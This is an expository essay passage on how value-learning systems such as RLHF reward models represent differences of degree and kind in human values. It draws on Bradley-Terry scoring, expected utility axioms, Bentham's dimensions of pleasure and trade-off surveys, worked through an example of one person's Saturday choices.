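# Representing differences in quality among human values for value learning

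## What it means for values to differ in quality

Value learning is the attempt to build a system that infers what a person values from her choices, statements or ratings, and then acts on those inferences. People have trouble writing down their values in full, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do harm, so some researchers want the system to learn values from evidence instead. LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion, credits the proposal to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011).

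Here, a difference in quality is any difference in how a person values two things that is missing from a record of which one she chose. A value learning system must keep some record of the person, and the simplest is a list of her choices. This list omits that she may want one thing far more than another, enjoy it for much longer, or doubt that it will happen at all. It also omits that one thing may matter to her in a way that no amount of the other could make up for.

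Value learning has three stages. The system gathers evidence, most often comparisons in which a person says which of two things she prefers. It then fits a value model, a function that predicts how she values outcomes, including ones she has never compared. Finally, it chooses actions according to the values the function assigns to their results. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the early success of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences, train a reward model (the usual name for the value model in this setting) on those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. In an early landmark, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul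 Christiano and colleagues had a human overseer compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and treated the overseer's preferences as though a reward function had generated them.

Developers usually pool the judgments of many people, but the method doesn't require this. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) describes a bank of reward models, one for each user, each trained only on that user's comparisons.

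Suppose Mara has a free Saturday and three ways to spend it. She can watch television for three hours, which is certain to be available and gives her 2 units of pleasure an hour. She can play in a string quartet for two hours, which gives her 5 units an hour if the session takes place, with a probability of 0.9. Or she can visit her estranged brother for four hours. The visit will be tense, and the chance that it ends in reconciliation is 0.5. It has no hourly rate of pleasure.

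### From comparisons to scores

Turning comparisons into scores takes a statistical model, and the predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). They also give the reason for starting from comparisons: people often find it far easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give each a calibrated score. The model is much older than machine learning. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to measure what he called playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). Its usual form is:

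P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when she has to choose between A and B. r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and a higher score means the option attracts her more. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. If the two scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability of picking A is about 0.73; a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability never reaches 1, so there is always some chance that she picks B through a slip or a change of mind.

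The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. Each extra unit of gap in A's favor multiplies the odds of picking A by e. The formula can also convert frequencies into gaps. If Mara picked the quartet over television nine times in ten, the gap between them would be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. With many options, a computer searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded choices jointly most probable. In a reward model, a neural network computes r from a description of the option, so the model can score options that nobody has compared.

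Giving each option a single score limits which preferences the model can represent. Suppose Mara picked the quartet over television 73% of the time, and television over the visit 73% of the time. Each gap in score is 1, so the gap between the quartet and the visit must be 2, and the model predicts that she picks the quartet over the visit 88% of the time, whatever she actually does. Fang and colleagues note that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but the model has only n − 1 free numbers to describe them. With twenty options, that means 19 numbers for 190 pairs. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences and a single scalar reward among the model's assumptions, and adds that real data often violate them.

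Few people who use the model take it as a theory of what values are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation, and recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from training instead of reading its raw score as an absolute utility. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to predict choices, but such a test doesn't show how well the scores describe the person's values.

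### Order, distance and chance

Ordinal information gives only the order in which a person ranks her options, while cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. A single choice is ordinal, but Bradley–Terry scores are cardinal in form. Their extra information comes from how often she picks each option and from an assumption about how her choices vary.

Decision theorists can also measure the gaps with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The ranking would be the same whether Bangkok was nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out how good Bangkok is relative to the other two, a researcher can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent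 between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are set at 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4, which represents the same preferences.

The calculation uses expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Ordinal numbers cannot be used in this sum because they show only the order of the outcomes. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But relabeling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order and raises the second average to 5, above the first. Two of Mara's three options depend on chance, so a system cannot work out from a ranking of the possible outcomes alone which option she would want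 it to arrange.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out four conditions that a person's preferences must meet for expected utility to describe those preferences.

Completeness means that, of any two options, a person ranks one at least as high as the other. The Encyclopedia questions whether this must hold for very unlike options, such as two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. If "preference" just means what a person chooses, however, completeness holds automatically, since she has to choose something.

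Transitivity means that if she ranks the quartet at least as high as television, and television at least as high as the visit, she also ranks the quartet at least as high as the visit. The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with circular preferences makes a series of trades, pays for one of them, and ends up with what she started with minus the money.

Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good option, a person find some lottery between the bad and the good exactly as attractive as the middling one. No outcome can then be so terrible that she would refuse even the smallest chance of it for a modest gain. Many people feel that no chance of death is worth ten dollars, though they would presumably accept the small risk of being killed crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

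Independence means that the parts two gambles share do not affect how she ranks them. If she ranks the quartet at least as high as television, she should also rank a coin flip between the quartet and a free dinner at least as high as a coin flip between television and the same dinner.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the person does. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

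Utilities from gambles and scores from choice frequencies are different measurements, and they need not agree. AI researchers commonly assume a link between them. The most common model of noisy choice, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. For two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities as the scores. Doubling β has the same effect on her choices as doubling every utility, so a steady person with mild preferences can behave identically to an erratic person with strong ones.

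### Degree and kind

In machine learning, "quality" often means an item's overall score. Pukdee and colleagues, for example, refer to each item's latent quality score. Representing values requires distinguishing two senses of the word, because a difference in quality may be one of degree or of kind.

Two things differ in degree when one has more of something they both have. The quartet gives Mara more pleasure per hour than television does, but for a shorter time and with less certainty. Jeremy Bentham tried to list all the dimensions along which pleasures differ in this way. People may disagree about how to combine these dimensions, but nothing so far stops them from placing television and the quartet on one scale.

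A difference in kind is harder to place there. John Stuart Mill claimed that some pleasures are worth more than any amount of others, and reconciliation with a brother might be worth more than any amount of television. Mara might also be unable either to rank reconciliation against music or to call them equally good, or she might value the two for such different reasons that "how much" is the wrong question.

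If even the slightest chance of reconciliation outweighs any amount of television for her, her preferences violate the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. If she can neither rank two options nor call them equal, her preferences violate the completeness axiom. "Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility" (*Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, 2022) lists unbounded value and incommensurable goods among the four major challenges to the theory. A system can still fit a single score to her preferences, and the score may predict most of her choices, but it will misrepresent some of those preferences.

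### Three meanings of certainty

Television is certain, the quartet has a probability of 0.9, and reconciliation has a probability of 0.5. These are the probabilities that the valued outcomes occur, which is what "certainty" refers to unless otherwise noted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, probabilities can represent either a person's degrees of belief or objective chances. If Mara's brother has already resolved never to forgive her, the real chance of reconciliation is much lower than her belief of 0.5.

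Certainty can also mean how sure a person is that she values the outcome. Mara might be confident that her brother will make peace but unsure whether she wants him back in her life. *Utility Theory* (1988) mentions a branch of mathematical psychology that tries to model variability and vagueness in preference. The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate term for either. If Mara picks the visit over television half the time, the two scores are equal, whether she is indifferent, torn, or not paying attention.

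The learner's confidence can also differ. Dewey proposed giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed so far, and having it act on the expected value across the pool. This kind of confidence depends on the amount of evidence. Whether Mara picks the quartet nine times in ten or ninety times in a hundred, the estimated gap is about 2.2, but its standard error is roughly 1.05 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, even if Mara herself hasn't changed.

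None of the three is the probability on the left of the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the probability that she makes a certain choice.

### What one pick leaves out

Suppose Mara goes to the quartet, and the system records that she chose it over television and over the visit. These records show that the quartet's score is higher than the other two, but not how much higher. Widening these gaps always makes the recorded choices more probable, so the fitting procedure has no finite best answer unless the developer adds a restriction.

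Very different people could have produced this log. Mara may love playing, or she may find it only slightly less dull than television. Perhaps she would have stayed at home if the session had been half as long or the risk of cancellation a little greater, or perhaps she would not give up music for any number of evenings in front of a screen. She may never have judged the quartet better than seeing her brother, but been unable to compare the two and had to choose by Saturday. She may have gone because she had promised the cellist, or she may have been afraid to visit her brother and regretted not going by Sunday.

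Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of the point for language models. If one model is better on one prompt and a second model is better on another, two people can agree about which response is better on each prompt but want different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Since their ordinal records are identical, any algorithm that receives only those records must return the same model for both people, and that model will be wrong for one of them. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while the other model is better on two other prompts by 0.2 each, so counting wins favours the other model. The theorem is a worst-case result. An ordinal record may often lead to the right decision, but it cannot guarantee one for every possible preference.

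There are five main views of what a fuller record of a person's values should contain. The first is that value is made of measurable dimensions, and the second is that a person's own trade-offs set the weights. The third is that some values outrank any amount of others, the fourth is that some values cannot be ranked against each other, and the fifth is that values are reasons and standards, not amounts. These views differ on whether choices reveal how strongly a person values something, whether intensity, duration and certainty combine by a formula, and who should correct a person's trade-offs when they are misleading.

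## The view that value is made of measurable dimensions

Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, held that lawmakers should aim at pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and so have to know what each pleasure and pain is worth. Chapter IV lists seven "circumstances" on which that worth depends. In a footnote to the 1823 edition, Bentham reports that people had begun to call these circumstances "elements or dimensions of value".

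On this view, the value of an option to Mara is a quantity that a system could calculate from how pleasant the option is, how long it would last, how likely it is, how soon it would happen, and what it would lead to.

### The seven dimensions

Intensity and duration describe the experience itself. The quartet gives Mara 5 units of pleasure an hour for two hours.

Certainty and nearness in time (Bentham's "propinquity") describe the person's position relative to the experience, and they matter only while the pleasure is still ahead of her. If the quartet does meet, her having given the session a 0.9 chance the day before doesn't make the music any worse. A session next month could also be as good as one today.

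Fecundity is the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains. Purity is the chance that a pleasure is not followed by pains, or that a pain is not followed by pleasures. Bentham adds that, strictly, both are properties of the act, not of the pleasure or pain it produces. Mara's visit starts with a tense afternoon, which in his terms is an impure pain because happier times may follow it.

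Extent is the number of people affected, so a model of one person does not include it. Such a model can still include her brother's happiness, but only for as much as it is worth to her.

To judge an act's effect on one person, Bentham values each pleasure and pain the act seems to produce at first, then each one it produces later, and weighs the total of the pleasures against the total of the pains. The later pleasures and pains enter the sum as separate items, each with its own intensity and duration. They already account for fecundity and purity, so these are not extra factors to multiply by, even though Bentham defines them as chances. He then repeats the process for everyone else affected, which is unnecessary in a model of Mara alone. He did not expect anyone to do all this before every decision, but thought people's judgments would be more exact the closer they came to it.

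Chapter IV has no rule for combining the intensity, duration, certainty and nearness of a single pleasure into one value. The obvious rule is to multiply the intensity by the duration and the probability. This gives television a value of 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and the quartet a value of 5 × 2 × 0.9 = 9. If the tense afternoon causes Mara 1 unit of pain an hour for four hours, the visit by itself has a value of −4.

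### The same sum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, uses a sum much like Bentham's. The program, or agent, receives a reward at each step and learns to act so that its expected return is as large as possible:

expected return = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually a little below 1, so a later reward counts for less than an equal reward now.

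| Dimension | Matching term | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | The size of the reward at one step | A reward need not measure pleasure |
| Duration | The number of steps that carry a reward | When γ is below 1, the later part of a long pleasure counts for less |
| Certainty | The probabilities in the average | Bentham lists certainty but gives no rule for weighting by it |
| Nearness | The power of γ | Bentham gives no discount rate, and γ can also stand for risk |
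| Fecundity | Later rewards of the same sign | The return includes later rewards that would have come anyway |
| Purity | The absence of later rewards of the opposite sign | The same as for fecundity |
| Extent | None | The agent adds up only its own rewards |

*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that a reinforcement learning agent is like a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the net pleasure it produces. Roff quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which rewards are primary and values are predictions of reward. Bentham similarly distinguishes a pleasure from the tendency of an act to produce pleasures. The comparison works for the arithmetic but less well for what the numbers mean, because a designer can attach a reward to anything. A chess program can receive one for winning without enjoying the game. A utilitarian also counts everyone's pleasure, while the agent's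 return corresponds only to the part of Bentham's procedure that deals with one person.

The discount factor causes a different problem for value learning. Suppose that Mara and her brother reconcile, but each year there is a 10% chance that they fall out permanently. The expected pleasure of each further year then shrinks by a factor of 0.9, as it would if the friendship were secure and Mara discounted the future at γ = 0.9 a year. A system that fitted γ to her choices alone could mistake her doubt that the reconciliation will last for impatience.

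### Computing what follows from an act

Most of the visit's important effects would come after Saturday. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes a formula for such effects. In its example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she thinks it will lower her chance of catching flu. A system that sees only her behaviour might wrongly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, and it would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid flu.

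The formula therefore keeps an outcome's intrinsic value apart from the difference it makes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

V(o) is the total value of outcome o to the person, r(o) is its intrinsic value, and x₁ to xₙ are the other outcomes it bears on. The simple version of Impact rearranges to:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

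The first bracket is how much better it is for the person if x happens than if it doesn't. The second is how much o raises the chance of x, according to her own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx specifies that these probabilities should reflect what o would cause, so an outcome doesn't gain value from good news that it merely indicates.

Suppose that reconciliation would bring Mara ten hours a year of her brother's company, at 3 units an hour, for five years. Reconciliation is worth 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 units, and not reconciling is worth 0. If the visit raises the chance of reconciliation from 0 to 0.5, its impact is 0.5 × 150 = 75. Adding the −4 for the afternoon gives the visit a total of 71, compared with 9 for the quartet and 6 for television.

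The guess about later effects decides the result. Even one year of her brother's company would put the visit ahead, at 11. With five years, the two options would tie if the chance of reconciliation fell to about 9%. But if his company were worth only half a unit an hour, the visit would total 8.5 and the quartet would win. Mara has played in quartets and watched television, so she has some evidence about what an hour of each is like, but she has much less about the next five years with her brother.

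The chance that he would make peace without the visit also matters. If it is 0.3, the visit raises it by only 0.2, so the visit's impact is 30 and its total is 26. If the chance without the visit is above about 0.41, the quartet is the better choice.

De Font-Reaulx contrasts his formula with the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to compute the value of a state from its reward and the discounted value of the states that may follow. Under the Bellman equation, the state of being vaccinated has the same value whether or not Miriam was already immune, because her chance of flu is then the same. Under the Impact formula, vaccination is worth more if she was not immune, because it protects her only in that case.

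This affects the value of a single outcome more than the choice between options. If Mara's brother has a 0.3 chance of making peace whatever she does on Saturday, undiscounted totals of everything to come give the visit 71 and the quartet 9 + 45 = 54. The Impact formula gives 26 and 9. The gap is 17 both times, so the system would make the same choice. But only the Impact formula separates what the visit contributes from what Mara could expect without it.

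Anyone who applies the formula also has to choose outcomes that don't overlap. For example, the value of reconciliation already includes the value of the family dinners it would lead to, so a separate Impact term for the dinners would count them twice.

De Font-Reaulx thinks people have a basic currency of subjective value but, unlike Bentham, finds it empirically implausible that this currency consists of pleasure and pain. His formula would work with any intrinsic values that a system could measure.

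### JEREMY and a learned scale of pleasantness

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program based on Bentham's arithmetic. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five levels of pleasure, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY scores the pleasure as 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. For each action, it multiplies the two scores for each person affected and adds the products. It then presents the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

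JEREMY has no separate entry for duration or nearness, so the user has to allow for them when she picks a level of pleasure. The scale leaves little room for this because it stops at 2. If Mara rated the quartet very pleasurable and very likely, it would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, the highest score any single estimate for one person can get. Five years of renewed friendship, rated very pleasurable and somewhat likely, would score 1.0, so the program would recommend the quartet.

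Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as people do, since it does the arithmetic strictly and can consider every available action. They gave up the theory because it conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions. It could, for example, permit killing one person to save five. This objection concerns trade-offs between people, so it has little force against a model of Mara alone. They then moved to a theory with several duties that can conflict, and found that fixed numerical weights could not capture how the duties relate. This finding is more relevant to Mara, because if her values relate to each other in equally complicated ways, a weighted sum may not capture them either.

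In *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, Majot and Yampolskiy also consider Bentham's calculus as a working ethics for AI agents. To make the calculations easier, they propose giving the machine synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, had language models learn a scale of pleasantness from examples. The scale is one part of ETHICS, a dataset for testing what language models know about morality. The paper cites Bentham for the idea that pleasure and pain especially influence well-being. Workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked the two by how pleasant they would be for the person described. In one pair, a person who bites into a sour apple is better off than one who bites into a capsule of laundry detergent. In another, learning of a cancer diagnosis on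 one's birthday ranks above learning of it on one's wedding day. Other workers ranked the scenarios again, and the researchers discarded those that caused substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs.

The researchers then tuned language models to give each scenario a single number and counted how often the numbers ranked a pair correctly. They chose rankings over ratings partly because scenarios that are about equally good would be hard to label on a coarse numerical scale.

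A model of this kind can score almost any situation that someone can describe in a sentence or two, which JEREMY could not do without a user's estimates. But it no longer separates the dimensions, so if it scores a long, mild pleasure above a short, intense one, the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to duration. The test also checks only the order of the scenarios, so a model could pass it and still get wrong how much more pleasant one scenario is than another. The workers ranked the scenarios as a "typical person from the US" would, so the scale reflects their judgment of what such a person finds pleasant, not the preferences of any particular person.

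### The case for keeping the dimensions apart

If the system shows Mara only a score of 71 for the visit, she has little basis for disputing it. If it also shows her the 0.5, the ten hours a year, the 3 units an hour and the five years behind that score, she can tell it that her brother lives abroad and that they would meet for two hours a year at most. The total then falls to 11, and she can see why.

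Separate dimensions also let a system value options that Mara has never compared. Suppose a choir offers her a place, singing gives her 4 units an hour, and a rehearsal is certain to last an hour and a half. The rehearsal is then worth 6, the same as her evening of television. The system can also predict that she would switch from the quartet to television if the session lasted only one hour, or if its chance of taking place dropped below 0.6.

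This advantage grows as a system becomes able to affect more of a person's life. De Font-Reaulx points out that people care about many outcomes they never get to act on. He has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. Other people can predict this without watching him deal with scorpions, because they know he cares about his health. He says that prediction would be fairly easy if people valued things exactly in proportion to pleasure and pain, but he doubts that they do. His argument supports breaking a value into its parts even if some of those parts are not amounts of pleasure.

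Such predictions assume that the numbers hold across situations. The third hour of television may be duller than the first, and a rate Mara reports on a tired evening may not hold on a free Saturday. Her memory may not help much with durations either, since people often give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they look back on it, a tendency psychologists call duration neglect.

### Where the intensity numbers come from

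A clock can measure the length of the quartet session, and past cancellations give some idea of its probability, but there is no comparable source for its intensity of 5 units an hour. Bentham's evidence that people already reason in his way does not supply one either. *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* gives the example of an estate in land, which is valuable for the pleasures it brings its owner and the pains it lets him avoid. Its value depends on how long he will hold it, how certain he is to get it, and how soon. The intensity of the pleasures, Bentham writes, "is never thought of", because it depends on how each owner uses the land. Their fecundity and purity are ignored for the same reason. Buyers of land therefore consider only three of the six dimensions that apply to one person, and leave out intensity, the hardest to measure. In 1822 Bentham conceded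 that intensity could not be expressed precisely, though he thought the other dimensions could.

The gap matters because the missing number can determine the choice. If the quartet gave Mara 3 units an hour instead of 5, it would total 5.4, less than television.

The numbers also need a meaningful zero. Suppose a scale gives the right gaps between experiences but puts its zero in an arbitrary place, so that every hourly rate is 10 too high. Television becomes 12 × 3 = 36 and the quartet 15 × 2 × 0.9 = 27, which reverses their order because the extra 10 is added for every hour and television lasts longer. Multiplying by duration makes sense only if 0 stands for an hour that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities and the scores in a Bradley–Terry model both have an arbitrary zero, so a system cannot simply use either as the intensities in Bentham's sum.

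In *The Hedonical Calculus*, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth (1879) took as an axiom that pleasure is measurable and that every pleasure is commensurable with every other. His unit was the just-perceivable increment, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, traces the idea to German psychophysics, where Gustav Fechner and others had studied how the strength of a sensation grows with the strength of the physical stimulus.

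Suppose Mara goes through four noticeable steps from a neutral state to the pleasure of television, and ten to the pleasure of the quartet. The quartet is then two and a half times as intense, which matches the rates of 2 and 5. Edgeworth concluded that an hour of the quartet is as worth seeking as two and a half hours of television. Because the count starts from a neutral state, it also sets the zero point.

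Edgeworth needed a reason to treat every step as equal. In 1881 he argued that a person could prefer one just-perceivable increment to another only because it contained more pleasure. But an increment with noticeably more pleasure would consist of at least two steps, so it would not be just perceivable. He admitted that this was no proof and that the equality had to be postulated. The argument assumes that a person could prefer one step to another only for its amount of pleasure, which is much of what a critic of the view would deny. A count of steps may also measure how finely Mara can tell her pleasures apart rather than how strong they are.

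Values are also hard to measure in practice. A psychologist can make a light slightly brighter or a weight slightly heavier until someone notices the difference, but cannot add reconciliation with a brother a little at a time. *Why the Intrinsic Value of Hedonic Sensations Is Not Quantifiable (2019)* argues more generally that a sensation's duration has at least a rough place on the same scale of time as the physical event that causes it, but its intensity has no such place on the scale of its stimulus. If this is right, intensity cannot be quantified, even with better instruments.

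Some economists accepted Bentham's list of dimensions but had doubts about the unit. William Stanley Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, adopted the four dimensions that apply to a pleasure considered by itself. But an essay in *Economic essays* quotes him as saying that people can "seldom or never" state that one pleasure is an exact multiple of another, and as hesitating to say that anyone would ever measure feelings directly.

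Edgeworth also used his unit to compare people, with much worse results. Baccini shows that Edgeworth's formula multiplied each being's pleasure by a "capacity for pleasure", which he tied to its place in a supposed order of evolution. He used this capacity to justify giving more to those he ranked higher. The multiplier makes no difference in a model of Mara alone, since it would scale all her pleasures by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

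*Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens, 2019) proposes measuring the intensity of pleasure by adapting von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to use time instead of chance. This gives a ratio scale, which has a true zero and therefore allows statements such as "twice as pleasant". For example, if Mara finds one hour of the quartet as good as two and a half hours of television, the quartet is two and a half times as pleasant per hour. This method avoids having to count noticeable steps, but it works only if each extra hour of television adds as much as the hour before.

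## The view that a person's own trade-offs set the weights

On this view, a system can take its weights from the rates at which a person gives up one thing for another. If Mara would give up at most 2.5 hours of television for an hour of playing in the quartet, an hour of playing counts 2.5 times as much for her as an hour of television. This holds whether she likes the quartet because it is fun, because she is proud of her playing, or because the cellist is an old friend. Nobody has to find a unit of pleasure, or assume that pleasure is what she wants.

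In practice, this view and Bentham's sum often agree. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave survey respondents hypothetical choices and also asked which option they expected to be better for their well-being. Respondents usually chose the option they expected to be better. When the two differ, Bentham's sum favors the option with more expected happiness, while this view favors the one the person chose.

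### From indifference to an exchange rate

To find Mara's exchange rate, a system can hold one side of an offer fixed and change the other. Suppose she prefers an hour of the quartet to one hour of television, but prefers four hours of television to an hour of the quartet. Somewhere in between is an amount of television that she finds exactly as attractive as the hour of playing. If both are certain and the amount is 2.5 hours, then

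1 × w(quartet) = 2.5 × w(television), so w(quartet) / w(television) = 2.5

where w is the value to her of one hour. The calculation gives only the ratio. If an hour of television is the unit, an hour of the quartet is worth 2.5, and Saturday's two-hour session with its 0.9 chance of taking place is worth 2.5 × 2 × 0.9 = 4.5 hours of television. That beats the three hours on offer.

The system could also skip the multiplication and ask how many hours of guaranteed television she would accept in place of the session, which might be cancelled. If she says 4 hours instead of the 4.5 that multiplying gives, the risk of cancellation bothers her more than the formula accounts for.

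The offer has to specify what happens in the time left over. If Mara plays for an hour instead of watching television for 2.5 hours, she has an hour and a half to fill. If she would spend it ironing, she may ask for less television in exchange for playing. Her exchange rate therefore measures both activities against whatever she would do in the spare time.

The rate also depends on how much of each good she already has. After a week of rehearsals, she might swap an hour of playing for an hour of television. Economists therefore use marginal utility, the extra value a person gets from a small increase in something. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of their marginal utilities, and it holds only near her present situation.

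We can check exchange rates against each other. If an hour of the quartet is worth 2.5 hours of television to Mara, and an hour of television is worth half an hour of walking, then an hour of the quartet should be worth 1.25 hours of walking. If she says 3 hours, either one of her answers was careless or her trade-offs don't fit on a single scale.

### Paying in risk and paying in time

Health economists have long needed weights for things that have no market price, such as freedom from pain. They use them to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health during it. Two of their methods measure what a person would give up for better health. In the standard gamble, she says how much risk she would accept, and in the time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up.

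Suppose Mara has arthritis in her hands, which would otherwise last for the rest of her life. In a standard gamble, an interviewer describes a treatment that restores her to full health with probability p and kills her at once, without pain, with probability 1 − p. The interviewer then varies p. At 0.99 she takes the treatment, at 0.8 she refuses it, and at 0.95 she cannot decide. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the value of life with arthritis is

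0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

She would accept a 5% chance of death to be rid of the arthritis. If it hurt more, she would presumably accept a higher chance, so the method measures the intensity of her suffering by the risk she would accept. This is the same lottery that placed Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff, applied to states of health instead of holidays.

In a time trade-off, the interviewer offers Mara either 20 years with arthritis or a shorter life of x years in full health, and varies x until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at 18 years, then 20 × w = 18 × 1, and the weight w of a year with arthritis is 0.9. The method measures intensity by how much of her life she would give up to be free of arthritis, which here is two years in twenty.

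The two answers, 0.95 and 0.9, differ even though both describe Mara's hands. They are guaranteed to match only if she treats probability and duration as the two formulas assume, and people often don't.

Neither method needs death as an outcome. A gamble can put a weight on reconciliation with Mara's brother, which has no hourly rate of pleasure. The system offers her a choice between a guaranteed quartet session and a small chance of reconciliation, with an evening of television if it fails. On the pleasure totals from the previous view (10 for the session, 6 for television and 150 for reconciliation), she should be indifferent when the chance of reconciliation is about 0.028. If she is indifferent at 0.02, the step from television to reconciliation counts 50 times as much for her as the step from television to the quartet, rather than the 36 times those totals imply. The trade-off view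 takes 50 as her weight, whereas Bentham would have to call the difference a mistake or find some pleasure that the sum left out.

### A survey with pooled weights

In 2014 the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot published a survey that applied this reasoning to nearly everything people might want. They hoped to build an index of well-being modeled on GDP, which adds up quantities of goods at market prices. Family life and health have no market price, so they estimated marginal utilities to use in place of prices.

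The researchers compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics, and from their own discussions. About 4,600 American adults then chose between pairs of options that differed on two, three, four or six aspects. For example, one option might rate "somewhat higher" on health and the other "somewhat higher" on sense of purpose, with everything else equal for the next four years. Respondents marked how much they preferred their choice on a six-point scale.

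The economists ran a regression to find the weights that best fit all the answers. A weight of 0.46 means that switching which option is "much higher" on an aspect shifts the average answer by 46% of the preference scale.

The overall well-being of the respondent and her family had the highest weight in personal choices, at 0.46, followed by her family's happiness (0.43), her health (0.42) and being a good, moral person who lives by her values (0.40). Life satisfaction came eleventh, at 0.31. "The amount of pleasure in your life" came 73rd of the 108 ranked aspects, at 0.20, less than half the weight of family happiness. This counts against measuring all values by pleasure alone, although a "much higher" rating may not represent the same size of change for pleasure as for family happiness.

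Each respondent answered only eleven of these personal questions, far too few to estimate their 113 weights individually. The economists therefore pooled the answers as if everyone had the same weights. The resulting weights describe an average respondent and may be very different from Mara's.

### A survey with individual weights

In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected enough answers from each person to drop that assumption. The latest abstract reports over half a million choices by 896 online respondents, covering 126 aspects. The estimates are based on these respondents, who each answered enough sets of questions to cover all 126 aspects and made about 640 choices. An earlier abstract gave 3,358 respondents and over a million choices because it counted everyone who passed the quality checks.

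A respondent first rated, from 0 to 100, her level of each aspect over the past year. She then chose between small changes from those levels, such as raising her physical health by 4 points, from 58 to 62, or her family's happiness by 5 points, from 68 to 73. The size of each change was chosen at random from 1 to 8 points. In about half of the questions, both aspects got worse, and she had to pick the loss she minded less.

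If she never made a mistake, she would choose the option for which marginal utility per point, multiplied by the number of points, was larger. The researchers allowed for error by making the choice a matter of probability:

P(j over k) = Φ[(mⱼ − mₖ + ln(Δⱼ/Δₖ)) / σ]

Here mⱼ and mₖ are the natural logarithms of her marginal utilities for aspects j and k, and Δⱼ and Δₖ are the numbers of points on offer. The number σ is larger for people whose choices are more erratic. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and 1 into about 0.84.

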